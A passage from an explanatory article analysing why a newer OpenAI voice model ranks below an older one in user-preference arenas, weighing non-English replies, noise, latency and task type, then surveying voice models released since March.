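That would be a large drop, but the newer model has trouble with other languages. It answers about 20% of non-English prompts in English, twice the older model's rate. The extra wrong-language replies affect only about 3.5% of all comparisons. Even if they turned every win among those into a loss, they would explain roughly 11 of the 42 points. For language to explain the whole reversal, the newer model would also have to misunderstand many non-English prompts that it answers in the right language.

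**Noise** is a weaker explanation, because the newer GPT Realtime model scores eight percentage points higher than the older one on τ-Voice, which Riley describes as a test with heavy accents and background noise. Gosai and colleagues did find that GPT Realtime 1.5 was unusually sensitive to poor recordings, and noise hurts voice agents in general. According to QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), leading agents completed 31–51% of τ-Voice's tasks with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions. But τ-Voice's callers are synthetic voices speaking English, so the test could miss problems that noise causes with real speakers or in other languages.

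**Timing** probably matters even less. GPT Realtime 1.5 starts speaking 0.17 seconds sooner than GPT Realtime. If Gemini lost only 27 points for two extra seconds, 0.17 seconds is unlikely to explain a lead of 33 or more. The two models also have nearly the same results on pauses and interruptions.

The task may matter as much as the language. In a live call, the model has a set role as a dental receptionist, and the caller is likely to give a name, a number and a day of the week, which leaves less to guess. If it mishears Tuesday as Thursday, the caller can correct it and may forget the mistake by the end. In Voice Showdown, a user's eleven-second question could be about anything, and one mishearing can decide the vote. This would hurt GPT Realtime 1.5 most, since mishearing is its main weakness. Gosai and colleagues also found that the newer model loses less often on content when it understands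 the user, which fits its good results on longer tasks.

My best guess is that language and task both play a part, but nobody has separated their effects. The older model also had a higher task success rate, so the newer one isn't clearly better on calls. Scale could test the language explanation by publishing the two models' head-to-head results in English alone. If the newer model still lost, language could not be the main cause. Artificial Analysis could also test it by running its scenarios in Portuguese or Hindi.

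### The models released since March

Companies have replaced most of the models on the S2S launch list. Google followed Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, then released Gemini 3.8 Live on 15 September, according to *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026). SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) released Grok Voice 3.0 on 14 October and automatically moved developers who use its "latest" setting to the new version. Alibaba has followed Qwen 3 Omni with Qwen3.5 Omni and Qwen Audio 3.0.

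The leading models in Dictate are also a generation behind. Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, though Artificial Analysis ranks it as a general model rather than a voice model.

A newer OpenAI model can do better on tests than its predecessors and still be less popular. GPT-Realtime-2 passed 48.45% of *Audio MultiChallenge*'s tasks at its highest reasoning setting, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. GPT Realtime 1.5 passed 34.7%. But in Speech Agent Arena, GPT-Realtime-2 at high reasoning has 920 points, 80 fewer than GPT Realtime 1.5 and 47 fewer than the original GPT Realtime.

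GPT-Live-1 reversed the decline, scoring 1037 points when it uses OpenAI's Sol model for harder questions and 1027 when it uses Astra. The model, which OpenAI released on 8 July, listens while it speaks, as DeepLearning.AI explains in *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Scale would need its planned full-duplex mode to test this new ability.
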